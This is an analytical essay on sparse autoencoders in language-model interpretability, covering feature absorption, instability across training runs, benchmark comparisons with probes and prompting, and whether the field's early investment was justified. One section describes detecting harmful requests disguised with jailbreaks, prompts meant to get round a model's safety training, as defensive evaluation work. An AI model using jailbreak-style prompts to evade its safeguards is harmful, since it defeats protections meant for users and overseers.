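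They published in September 2024, at the height of the boom. By then the laboratories had been making dictionaries larger for months.

Matryoshka autoencoders use nested dictionaries to address absorption. Suppose the E latent is in the inner dictionary and the elephant latent is not. If the E latent stays off on "elephant", the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the E latent fires, the error falls to 1. Because the loss includes the inner dictionary's error, it rewards the E latent for firing on every word that begins with E.

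Nanda, whose students worked on the design, said it seemed to reduce such problems substantially. But it protects a general latent only from narrower ones outside its own inner dictionary, so two latents that enter at the same level can still absorb one another. It also doesn't help with concepts that are missing entirely from the dictionary.

### Different runs, different latents

If latents were the model's own features, retraining the autoencoder from a different random start should find them again. During the boom, the evidence for this looked good. In May 2024, Braun, Taylor and colleagues reported in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that their training runs were robust to the random seed, which in their case set both the starting weights and the choice of training text.

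In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the starting weights (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*). They paired the latents of two runs one to one and counted a latent as shared if its encoder row and decoder column both matched the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. In a smaller one for Pythia-160M, 42% were shared, and even with nine runs, about 35% of the latents in a given run appeared in no other.

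Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model could predict its activity well from that description. The latent matched to it in the other run was almost perpendicular to it. A single dictionary therefore leaves out interpretable latents that another run would find. The overlap between runs also shrank as dictionaries grew, though one would expect it to increase if larger dictionaries were converging on a fixed set of features.

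The earlier reports weren't simply mistaken, since they concerned small dictionaries trained with the original L1 penalty, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable than TopK. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that on GPT-2, at a similar sparsity, 0.3% of L1 latents almost never reappeared in other runs, compared with about 10% of TopK latents. However, the L1 reconstruction captured less of the variance in the activations (83% against 89%). The newer designs did better on the two standard metrics but lost some stability, which neither metric measures.

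Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 latents each and got a milder result than the 30% figure, with about half of the latents reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs. Their test was easier, because it compared only decoder columns and the dictionary was smaller. Removing the unstable latents hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the team removed four times as many of them to allow for how rarely they fire.

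The unstable latents weren't pure noise either. Their directions differed between runs but lay mostly in the same region of activation space, much as two people can draw different axes on the same sheet of paper. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data, in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 in nearly every run, while a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The team says this mechanism could explain the instability in real models, but that they haven't shown it explains all of it.

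### Making the results more stable

One fix is to train several autoencoders, pool their latents, drop near-duplicates and build a new dictionary from those that reappear most often. After brief retraining, Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary captured about as much variance as an ordinary one. This method requires several training runs, and longer training does not replace it, because about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

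A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee that the same latents fire on a given activation. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the same three directions gave the same activation with strengths (2, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1). *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves more generally that two encoders can use one dictionary, reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents. The paper proposes three changes: letting latents take negative values, penalising dictionaries in which latents that fire together point in similar directions, and replacing the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps.

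On artificial data, of the latents active in either of two runs, the share active in both rose from 11% with ordinary TopK to 99.7% with all three changes. On Pythia-160M, the share was 40% with TopK, 63% with negative values alone, 53% with the penalty added, and only 38% with all three changes, although that last version had the best reconstruction of the four. Nelson and colleagues blame the difficulty of training the more complicated encoder.

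They call this kind of consistency a "bare minimum" requirement, which seems right. Two runs can't both be correct if they disagree about how the model represents something, but they could agree and both be wrong in the same way, since absorption lowers the loss regardless of the random start.

### Partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested autoencoders on artificial data made by combining 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with 20 active at a time on average. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, four modern autoencoder designs each captured about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three, including Matryoshka, recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

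This was a severe test. By the k log(n/k) rule from compressed sensing, recovering 20 active directions out of 3,200 takes about 100 dimensions, times a constant, so the data had almost no dimensions to spare. For an autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 latents and 160 active, the rule gives about 980, and the model has 2,304 dimensions. The test's directions also fired independently, so there was no hierarchy for Matryoshka's nesting to exploit. Still, the test shows that good reconstruction guarantees little about whether the features are faithful.

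The team then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding parts of them at or near their random starting values. In the version that did best, each decoder column could move during training, but its cosine similarity with its random start had to stay at 0.8 or above. They compared these constrained autoencoders with fully trained ones on four standard measures. In the editing test, the goal is to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

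| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance captured by the reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretation score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and sparing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The result is less damaging than it sounds, because a "partly random" column can still have learned a good deal. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given concept, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.02. A column that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a concept, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers fixed the columns completely at their random starting values, the captured variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. Only the detection score did not fall much, at 0.70. They attribute this to chance,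 since some of the tens of thousands of latents will match any concept.

The experiment is therefore more informative about the measures than about the dictionaries, and the researchers call it a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". It still weakens much of the evidence cited for SAEs, since a dictionary whose columns had barely any chance to find the model's features could score nearly as well. Heap and colleagues had already shown that interpretation scores could be high on untrained language models. Stability is better at separating trained models from untrained ones, as Gerasimov and colleagues found that few latents reappeared across runs when GPT-2 had random weights.

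Averages across latents can mislead as well. Zhang and Wang point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (October 2026) that the usual scores count every latent equally, even though a few are far more active than the rest. In the median autoencoder they examined, the ten most frequently firing latents supplied 7.8% of all activity on an input, and in some they supplied over 30%. The most dominant latents were less interpretable and more likely to duplicate one another. Researchers who trace a computation through the strongest latents may therefore be relying on the least reliable labels. It is less clear how much harm this does, because a latent's activity is a poor guide to its influence, as the Kobe Bryant example showed.

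## Whether the features were useful compared with simpler methods

A dictionary could misrepresent parts of a language model and still be a useful tool. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind argued that if sparse autoencoders were going to help with a task as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already let researchers do something new. In early 2025 several groups ran tests of this kind, and simpler methods did better in most of them.

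### What counts as a fair baseline

A baseline is the method someone would use for the same job without a sparse autoencoder. For a fair comparison, researchers must give the baseline the same information and put the same effort into tuning it. If they use 1,000 labelled examples to pick the best of 16,000 latents, they should also train a linear probe on those 1,000 examples. They must also choose between methods before they see the test data, because the best of several hundred autoencoders will beat a single probe on some tests by luck.

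The right baseline depends on the question. Prompting is the right baseline for making a chatbot talk about baseball, because a user can simply ask it to. But how well prompting works is little evidence of whether a latent represents baseball, since developers trained the model to follow instructions.

Most demonstrations in 2023 and 2024 did not compare autoencoders with simpler methods for the same task. Anthropic compared latents with neurons, which many researchers had already given up on, and did not compare Golden Gate Claude with a prompt. Much of the other work measured reconstruction error. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for cases where autoencoders had helped with a practical task and listed only three. Each was a single example, and the baselines varied in rigour.

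One of the three came from Samuel Marks and colleagues, who worked on a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed that reliance by switching off latents related to gender, without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Other researchers later did well on the same task by deleting gendered words from the text. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but still thinks switching off latents could work where such shortcuts don't exist.

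### 113 classification tasks

Kantamneni's team collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. For each task, they ran Gemma 2 9B on the texts and recorded the activation at one layer on the last token. They repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

To build a probe from latents, the researchers picked the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) on them. Five baselines used the activation itself: logistic regression, logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The researchers chose from ten settings for every method.

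The comparison imitates a practitioner who, for each task, tries every method, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to the test data. The researchers ran this procedure with and without latent-based probes among the methods. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose a latent-based probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance.

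*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing* tested whether sparse autoencoder latents help probes in difficult conditions. The latents were expected to help because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents has less room to fit noise. The tests cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the training labels, and evaluated probes on text unlike the training text. The latents gave no meaningful overall advantage over simpler methods in any of these conditions.

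One latent separated English sentences that contained the phrase "living room" from those that didn't with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a positive example above a negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not fire on the French phrase at all. Someone relying on a label like "mentions of living rooms" would have missed this failure.

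Latents helped the team find faults in the datasets, but so did ordinary probes. One latent seemed to fire on ungrammatical text, but its output didn't match many of the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A vote among three language models classified 25% of the labels as wrong. The team later found that logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences. The latent classified the mislabelled sentences correctly considerably more often than the regression did, but all the methods had about the same accuracy overall, so the latent must have done worse on the other sentences.

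The team also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was not statistically significant. Their forum post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, concludes that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

### A baseline that only looked fair

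In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that sparse autoencoder latents were slightly better than raw activations at detecting biology-related misuse. Because a prompt has many tokens, they took each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt. They did the same for each entry of the raw activations, which handicaps that baseline because single entries usually have no meaning of their own.

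Suppose a concept is present when two entries are high on the same token. One prompt has two tokens with activations (1, 1) and (0, 0), and another has (1, 0) and (0, 1). Only the first prompt contains the concept, but the highest value of each entry is 1 in both, so the baseline can't distinguish them. A latent that adds the two entries reaches 2 on the first prompt and 1 on the second.

Kantamneni and colleagues built a better baseline that uses one learned direction to weight the tokens and another to detect the concept. On a random subset of their datasets, they first compared latents pooled over the whole prompt with probes that used only the last token, and the latents won 19.6% of the time. This fell to 8.7% when they added the better baseline and let both sides choose between pooled and last-token versions. When both sides used only the last token, the latents won 2.2% of the time.

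Jack Gallifant and colleagues also reported in 2025 that classifiers built on latents beat those built on activations, but their baselines used only the last token. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against blaming the whole disagreement on pooling, since the two studies also differ in other ways.

### Harmful requests in unfamiliar disguises

DeepMind's team chose a task with obvious practical value, detecting whether a user's request to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B was harmful. Some requests used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. A request counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked. The team trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including two jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They also turned harmful-looking text into harmless requests, for example by asking for synonyms of its key words.

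Smith and colleagues found that a linear probe on the whole activation generalised better than a probe on a few latents. They had expected the opposite, because a probe on a few latents should pick out concepts like danger and violence and ignore accidents of the training data. The linear probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could fit even the training set, and a probe on about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

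They also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstructions. It scored 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations on familiar test prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The reconstructions had therefore lost information that mattered mostly on unfamiliar prompts, and a test on familiar prompts alone would hardly have revealed this.

This test covered one concept in one model, and the probe was already near-perfect, so the autoencoder could hardly have beaten it. The autoencoder also helped improve the probe's training data. A latent for question marks led the team to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they fixed this before training the final probes. They suspect simpler methods would have exposed the flaw eventually. The team changed course partly because of other groups' failures in probing, steering and unlearning (making a model forget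 something).

Marks objected that even a perfect dictionary might not make sparse probes generalise better. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which isn't really a claim about sparse autoencoders. That seems right, so the result is weak evidence about whether the latents are faithful. But the dense probe is still the better choice for detecting harmful requests.

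### AxBench and steering

Steering had been the best-known demonstration of sparse autoencoders since Golden Gate Claude. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared steering with sparse autoencoders to the alternatives on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. It took 500 concepts for each of four layers from the published labels of Gemma Scope latents, so every concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. The supervised methods received 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

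In the steering test, the model answered everyday instructions while the researchers pushed it towards a concept. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0, while ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The detection test included difficult cases, such as texts that used a related word in another sense.

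| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |

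Prompting steered more than five times as well as a latent and nearly four times as well as the difference of averages. The difference of averages beat the latent on 58.7% of concepts, counting ties as half. The linear probe steered worse than the latent. Steering by adding a single direction worked badly with almost every method of finding that direction. The exception was ReFT-r1, which trains a direction for detection and steering together.

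Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised the autoencoders' detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, which suggests that many of the published labels were poor. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labels tend to describe particular tokens and miss abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the autoencoders' poor results. The word-counting score also suggests that the generated texts were fairly easy to tell apart.

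### The reply on steering

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, blamed the labels and replaced them. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and compared how often each latent fired in each post with the post's tags. They dropped tags with too few posts and latents that seemed to have little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs. Finally, they steered Gemma 2 9B with these latents and scored the answers as in AxBench.

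On several forums the latents scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study, far above the 0.165 in the table, but prompting still did better. The comparison with LoRA isn't matched, because LoRA's score came from the original concepts. The new concepts seem easier, since prompting also scored higher on them, so LoRA might have improved too. The study doesn't include a difference of averages computed from the same tagged posts, which would have been a fair baseline.

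AxBench started with a given concept, as a user would, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched dictionaries of 131,000 latents for pairs that worked well. A high score in their test shows that some latents steer well, but a user might still find no good latent for the concept they need.

The reply makes a good case that poor labels caused much of the autoencoders' failure in AxBench. The gap between steering with a latent and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept. Removing the check for effects on the output made only a modest difference, so latents chosen because they fire on a topic usually also pushed the model towards it. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production, and recommend it mainly for research.

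### Controlling the language of an answer

The widest gap came from *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which tests methods for making a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages. Lamsiyah and colleagues report its results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a combined score for the answer's language and relevance. Steering with a difference of averages scored 84.5, and a version that used a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3.

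The survey warns that the two settings differed. The plain method was applied at layer 20 and the autoencoder at layer 25, each selected from a different set of available layers. Both used a strength of 5, but the push may not have been equally strong. The result therefore shows that one complete procedure beat another, but not that the dictionary was the cause. Language is also easy to label, because any set of translated texts supplies examples, so a supervised direction should do well here.

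### Clear latents and useful latents

Wang and colleagues found a weak link between interpretability and usefulness for steering across 90 autoencoders, and the link varied with the number of latents active per token. Among autoencoders with about 50 active latents, the rank correlation was 0.54. At about 520, it was −0.22, though that was not clearly different from zero.

The team then picked latents for steering by amplifying one at a time, measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, and favouring those with the largest effects. Steering scores were on average 53% higher than with the best earlier selection method, though part of the gain may come from trying several groups of latents and keeping the best for each autoencoder. When the team compared the autoencoders using only these latents, the correlation between interpretability and steering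 disappeared. Looking for clear descriptions is therefore a poor way to find the latents that control a model best.

### Whether the benchmarks are reliable

Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench, the standard suite of measures, gave further reasons to distrust the two measures on which some autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained. The first tests whether removing a few latents harms one classifier and spares others. When Chanin scored the same autoencoder five times with different random seeds, the results varied by 23% of their average at one setting. The second tests how well an autoencoder can remove a misleading association, such as that between being a doctor and being male. Chanin tried it on autoencoders trained on artificial data with 16,384 known features. When many latents were removed, its scores became negatively correlated with how well the autoencoders had recovered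 those features.

The most reliable measure in the audit varied by only 0.2%. It was built on Kantamneni's method and 113 datasets, whereas SAEBench's original probing test used five. The audit therefore weakens claims that one autoencoder design is better than another, and it supports the kind of test in which autoencoders lost to probes. It does not cover AxBench or DeepMind's experiment.

The best-supported of these results is that probes detect known concepts better than sparse autoencoders do. This held across many datasets and two language models, in DeepMind's separate experiment, and in AxBench. Prompting's lead at steering also holds up, since even the reply to AxBench found it. It is much less certain that a latent steers worse than a difference of averages, because the gap in AxBench was small, many labels were poor, and the settings in the language benchmark differed. The judge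 in AxBench may also have made mistakes. Jørgensen and Hansen found that it gave a concept rating of 0 to some answers that matched the topic, although their small trial with students found no clear bias. None of these tests covers the discovery of concepts that nobody had listed, where sparse autoencoders have had their best results.

### Tests that researchers could have run in early 2024

Most of what the probing study needed existed before 2025. The basic baselines were old, and from February 2024 anyone could download Bloom's autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 Small. A student with one graphics card could have compared probes on latents with probes on activations across dozens of public datasets. The steering comparison was also cheap. Wu's team paid less than $0.00006 for each generated example, so 144 examples for each of 500 concepts would cost under $5. They used a model from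 July 2024. Earlier models would have cost more, but probably not enough to prevent the comparison.

In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, part of DeepMind's April 2024 update, Conmy and Nanda ran a small test of this kind on GPT-2 XL, starting from existing steering vectors. They measured how often the steered model used words related to the target, and how much the steering damaged its predictions on ordinary text. For anger, a single latent gave a better trade-off than the original vector (the activations on "Anger" minus those on "Calm"). For weddings, a set of hand-picked interpretable latents did notably worse than the original vector. Removing latents for irrelevant things, such as blank spaces, from the original wedding vector improved it.

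Conmy and Nanda called this one of the first successes for autoencoders in controlling a language model, and they were open about the mixed results. The autoencoder did better in one comparison and worse in the other, each time against a vector made from a single pair of prompts, which was a good reason to run the same comparison on a hundred concepts. At the time, a poor result would have been easy to blame on their particular autoencoder, since most of its latents never fired. That explanation became weaker in the summer of 2024, when DeepMind released Gemma Scope. AxBench and the probing study, which both used Gemma Scope, came out about six months later.

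Sparse autoencoders could have been compared with simpler methods even earlier. According to a comment on DeepMind's March 2025 post, participants in the MATS programme compared several ways of finding directions in 2023. Linear probes classified well, but their directions were no use for steering, while the difference between class averages worked for both. The group did not include sparse autoencoders, although Cunningham was working on them in the same programme.

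## Whether it was reasonable to adopt the method before it was proven

Sparse autoencoders became the default tool months before anyone had compared them broadly with simpler methods, so adoption ran ahead of the evidence. That alone doesn't make adopting them a mistake. Researchers often have to work on a method before they can prove it, and the decision to do so can be reasonable even if the method later falls short.

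### What critics said in 2024

On 5 May 2024, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on the method would do, each with a probability. When *Scaling Monosemanticity* came out later that month, he judged that it had done three of the ten things, the only three he had thought more likely than not. He still wrote that it had fallen short of his expectations. His probabilities added up to 3.74, so he had expected that many achievements on average. He gave the paper a score of −0.74, which is the difference between three and 3.74, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

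Casper's objection to the experiments was stronger. Anthropic had presented striking latents and shown what they could do. Casper wanted researchers to choose a list of edits in advance, try to make them with a sparse autoencoder, and compare the results with finetuning and other ways of changing a model. He accepted that the comparison would be awkward, since training an autoencoder takes a lot of compute before it can be used for any edits. One reader replied that independent researchers could run some of these experiments, whereas they couldn't test whether the method scaled. That division of labour is fair as long as somebody runs the experiments, but broad comparisons didn't appear until early 2025.

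Casper also worried that people outside the field would overestimate its progress. The venture capital firm a16z had claimed in a policy paper that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Readers pointed out that Anthropic had never said so, and Casper mostly accepted this, but he still expected headline claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" to contribute to the misconception.

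Potts made the broader criticism on 5 August 2024, when he wrote on Twitter that the rapid convergence on sparse autoencoders "seems premature to me". He said there was no record of empirical successes to justify focusing on them and excluding other options. Potts works on causal methods, which compete with sparse autoencoders for attention, so he had an interest in saying this. His claim about the record was slightly too strong, because Casper had already praised Marks's work, which included the experiment on biographies, as a proof of concept on a task of practical value. But half a year later, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could match the autoencoders on several uses that had at first looked promising.

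### Nanda's bet

Nanda defends his early enthusiasm by pointing to the method's potential, not by claiming that it had already worked. In *[Fireside Chat] White-box Methods for AI Control* (Nanda and Clymer, 2025), he recalled that about a year earlier he had thought there was a "decent chance" that sparse autoencoders were "a really big deal", and that researchers should therefore study and improve them. He told 80,000 Hours that they were worth a lot of effort in case they turned out to be a game changer.

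A large investment in an unproven method was justified only if the potential payoff was very large. If the method had promised to help only occasionally, it would have deserved just a few researchers. Smith and colleagues write that the field's investment was "most justified" by the hope that the method would transform everything else researchers wanted to do. If it had made any activation readable, it would have been easier to detect deception, steer models and trace their computations.

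Some users did not need such a large benefit to justify adopting the method. Marks, who used latents to edit a classifier, had long thought that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, a vague and approximate version should already be useful. In a discussion with DeepMind researchers after their March 2025 post, he realised that many people, perhaps most, had seen sparse autoencoders as a step towards a complete and accurate account of what a model computes. He agreed that those people, whose hopes could have justified the largest commitment to the method, should change their minds much more than he should.

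The other question is whether the chance was "decent". Nanda never put a number on it. Supporters had the theory of superposition and some encouraging results on small models. Potts accepts that an airtight mathematical argument could justify heavy investment before the experimental results are in, but he thinks this one was shaky. More than one dictionary can reconstruct the activations without error, and increasing sparsity tends to make latents easier to read but the reconstruction less faithful. Both problems were visible in 2023. They should have made a careful supporter less confident of finding the model's true features, but they were much weaker reasons to doubt that the method would find something useful.

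A bet on an unproven method also needs some result that would count as failure, and there is none if researchers keep changing their reason for using the method. Nanda says that when he gave up on finding a model's true concepts, his "next rationalization" was that a flawed method might still help with real tasks. To his credit, his team then tested this new reason, and he concluded that the successes did not match the field's investment. He criticizes people who say that the method will match probes in a year and beat them a year later, calling this "kind of an unfalsifiable position".

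### Room to explore in a young field

In March 2024, while the method was spreading, Olah and Jermyn offered a different defence in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that mature fields can compare hypotheses with a single number because researchers already know which hypotheses to consider. A physicist in the 1800s who listed possible explanations for the Sun's energy would have missed nuclear physics. They say interpretability is at a similar stage, so researchers should look closely at detailed results and distrust summary statistics.

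To tell real findings from wishful ones, "Reflections on Qualitative Research" proposes looking for a "signal of structure", a pattern too intricate to be noise that must come from the object being studied rather than from the measuring instrument or some other source. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells have this signal, and they would be convincing even if he had looked at hundreds of dull things first and reported none of them.

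Even if Anthropic cherry-picked its examples, some of them were informative. Nobody expected a latent for Base64 strings that decode to ordinary text, and one such latent is interesting however many dull ones surround it. But a pattern like this is evidence about the network only if it doesn't come from another source. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image a network attends to but can look richly structured because the image itself is. Sparse autoencoders have the same problem with text, since they find readable latents even in untrained networks. A striking dashboard of a latent's activations therefore needs a control, which few demonstrations had.

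The essay is also a weaker defense of the work done in 2024 than one might expect. Olah and Jermyn warn against defining a metric, claiming that it tracks a property of interest, and then measuring it very rigorously. The trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction was such a metric, and many researchers spent the year improving it. Testing whether a classifier catches harmful requests is different, because researchers know the right answers. The essay therefore supports reading latents closely, but gives no reason to skip a comparison with a linear probe.

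Potts doubts that the exploratory phase ever ends. In linguistics, where he started out, Noam Chomsky named an approach the "Minimalist Program" in 1995, and linguists still joke that it hasn't become more than a program. Potts also thinks benchmarks cost too little to crowd out exploration. His group built the AxBench benchmark in a few months on a very small budget, and he says Anthropic could produce a new variant every week without noticing the expense.

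The essay is also hard to use as a defense of what happened. If researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider, they should try many approaches. That supports letting Anthropic's team follow its curiosity, but it counts against most of the field pursuing the same approach.

### Flaws that users of the method found

Supporters can also say that adopting the method early helped produce the evidence against it. AxBench and the probing study both relied on DeepMind's free autoencoders, and several of the critics, such as Chanin, used the method themselves. At a NeurIPS workshop in 2024, Nanda gave an invited talk, *Sparse Autoencoders*, about how well the method worked and its biggest problems. So the people most committed to the method were examining the evidence while it was still popular. A reader of Casper's post argued more generally that hype is useful because it draws sharp criticism.

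Wide adoption explains the volume of criticism, since a method with ten users would never have had so many audits. It explains the timing less convincingly, because some of the tests didn't need a large field. Anthropic ran its control with shuffled weights in 2023 with a small team, and a student could have compared latents with probes in early 2024. Most researchers working on the method that year worked on better designs, and Nanda later said that trying the method on tasks was a far more productive way to do research.

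Popular methods also get more scrutiny, which can make them look worse than others. Researchers now know in detail how sparse autoencoders fail but know less about how less popular methods fail, so they can't be sure the time spent on sparse autoencoders would have been better spent elsewhere.

### How to divide 100 researchers

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), Potts objects to the convergence on one method and says the rational response to the evidence in 2024 would have been a diversified portfolio. He still wants interpretability to carry on in the same "creative, chaotic" way. He has seen neural networks, language generation and reinforcement learning go from unfashionable to dominant, which has made him wary of dismissing anything.

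A hypothetical example shows how the field should have divided its researchers between methods. Suppose 100 researchers can work on either an established method or a new one. If n people work on the established method, their results are worth √n, so four times as many people produce only twice as much value, because the easiest discoveries come first. Researchers expect the new method to be twice as valuable, so n people working on it would be expected to produce results worth 2√n.

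| New method | Established method | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 20.0 |
| 95 | 5 | 21.7 |
| 80 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 21.2 |
| 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

One more person adds about 1/√n to the total when n people work on the new method, and about 1/(2√m) when m people work on the established one. These gains are equal when n is four times m, so the best split of 100 researchers is 80 on the new method and 20 on the established one. It is therefore reasonable for four in five researchers in this field to work on one unproven method. Putting everybody on it would be a mistake, because moving one person back to the established method raises the total from 20 to 20.9.

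The result depends heavily on the assumption that returns grow with the square root of the number of researchers, n. If each extra researcher added as much as the last, all 100 should work on the better method. If returns fall off more slowly than the square root, such as n to the power 0.8, the best split is about 97 to 3. Shared tools slow the fall in returns, since one person's free autoencoders save work for everyone else. If people on the same method mostly duplicate one another's work, returns fall off faster and the best split is more even.

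The example also has only one alternative to the new method, but in 2024 researchers could have worked on linear probes, on steering with differences of averages, on Potts's causal methods, or on decomposing a model's weights, as Sharkey's group later did. With four alternatives, each worth half as much as the new method, the best share for the new method falls from 80 to 50. Garriga-Alonso would reject this step because he thinks finding the concepts a model uses is the only way to make progress on fully understanding it, and sparse autoencoders are the best attempt so far. But researchers also had goals other than full understanding, and the other methods serve some of them.

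Finally, researchers have to estimate how valuable the new method is, and they may be wrong. If the two methods are in fact equal, the 80–20 split produces 13.4, only slightly less than the 14.1 from an even split, while putting all 100 people on the new method would produce only 10. Keeping some people on other methods sacrifices little and limits the loss if researchers were impressed by the wrong demonstration.

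### Long shots and early tests

"Twice as valuable" in the example is an average, so it could describe a method that is worthless nine times out of ten and otherwise 20 times as valuable as the established one. This is closer to Nanda's description of his bet. The best split is still 80 to 20, but nine times out of ten the 80 researchers produce nothing and the field's total is 4.5. Most people looking back would then call the decision foolish, although it was the best one available. The disappointments of 2025 therefore can't show by themselves that the investment was a mistake. Sparse autoencoders also didn't prove worthless, and in June 2026 Anthropic was still describing them as "a valuable tool".

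Early testing is also very valuable when a method is a long shot. Suppose the researchers could find out at the start, without any effort, whether the new method was worthless. In the nine bad cases, they would all stay with the established method and produce 10. In the good case, nearly all of them would switch and produce about 200. The average is 29, compared with 22.4 for the best split without a test. In this example, the lack of a test lowers the average more than twice as much as the overcrowding does.

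Any real test takes effort, and none is conclusive. Nanda points out that techniques that end up excellent often start out much worse than rivals on which people have spent years, so an early comparison with probes could have led researchers to abandon a good method. But they could have used a poor result to decide how many people should join, without abandoning the method. Google DeepMind's team has since adopted a rule of this kind for open-ended projects. In its December 2025 post, the team recommends exploring freely for a fixed period, suggesting two weeks, and then looking for a task that would confirm the findings. Researchers may continue without such a task if they make a deliberate decision to do so, but the team advises extending the period only once.

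Nobody measured what share of the field worked on sparse autoencoders in 2024. It was never 100%, since Anthropic had groups working on other problems and some of Nanda's students did well without autoencoders. Nanda still thinks the share was too high. He told 80,000 Hours that this holds even for people who only ever cared about discovering unexpected concepts, which he thinks is what the method does best. He is also much less confident now that he can predict which elaborate techniques will matter, which is a reason to spread the field's effort even when one technique looks most promising.

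The same arithmetic applies as researchers move away from sparse autoencoders. If they now think the method is worth half as much as the best alternative, the right number of people working on it in the two-method example is 20 out of 100, rather than none. Smith and colleagues also said that further work on the method would be valuable.
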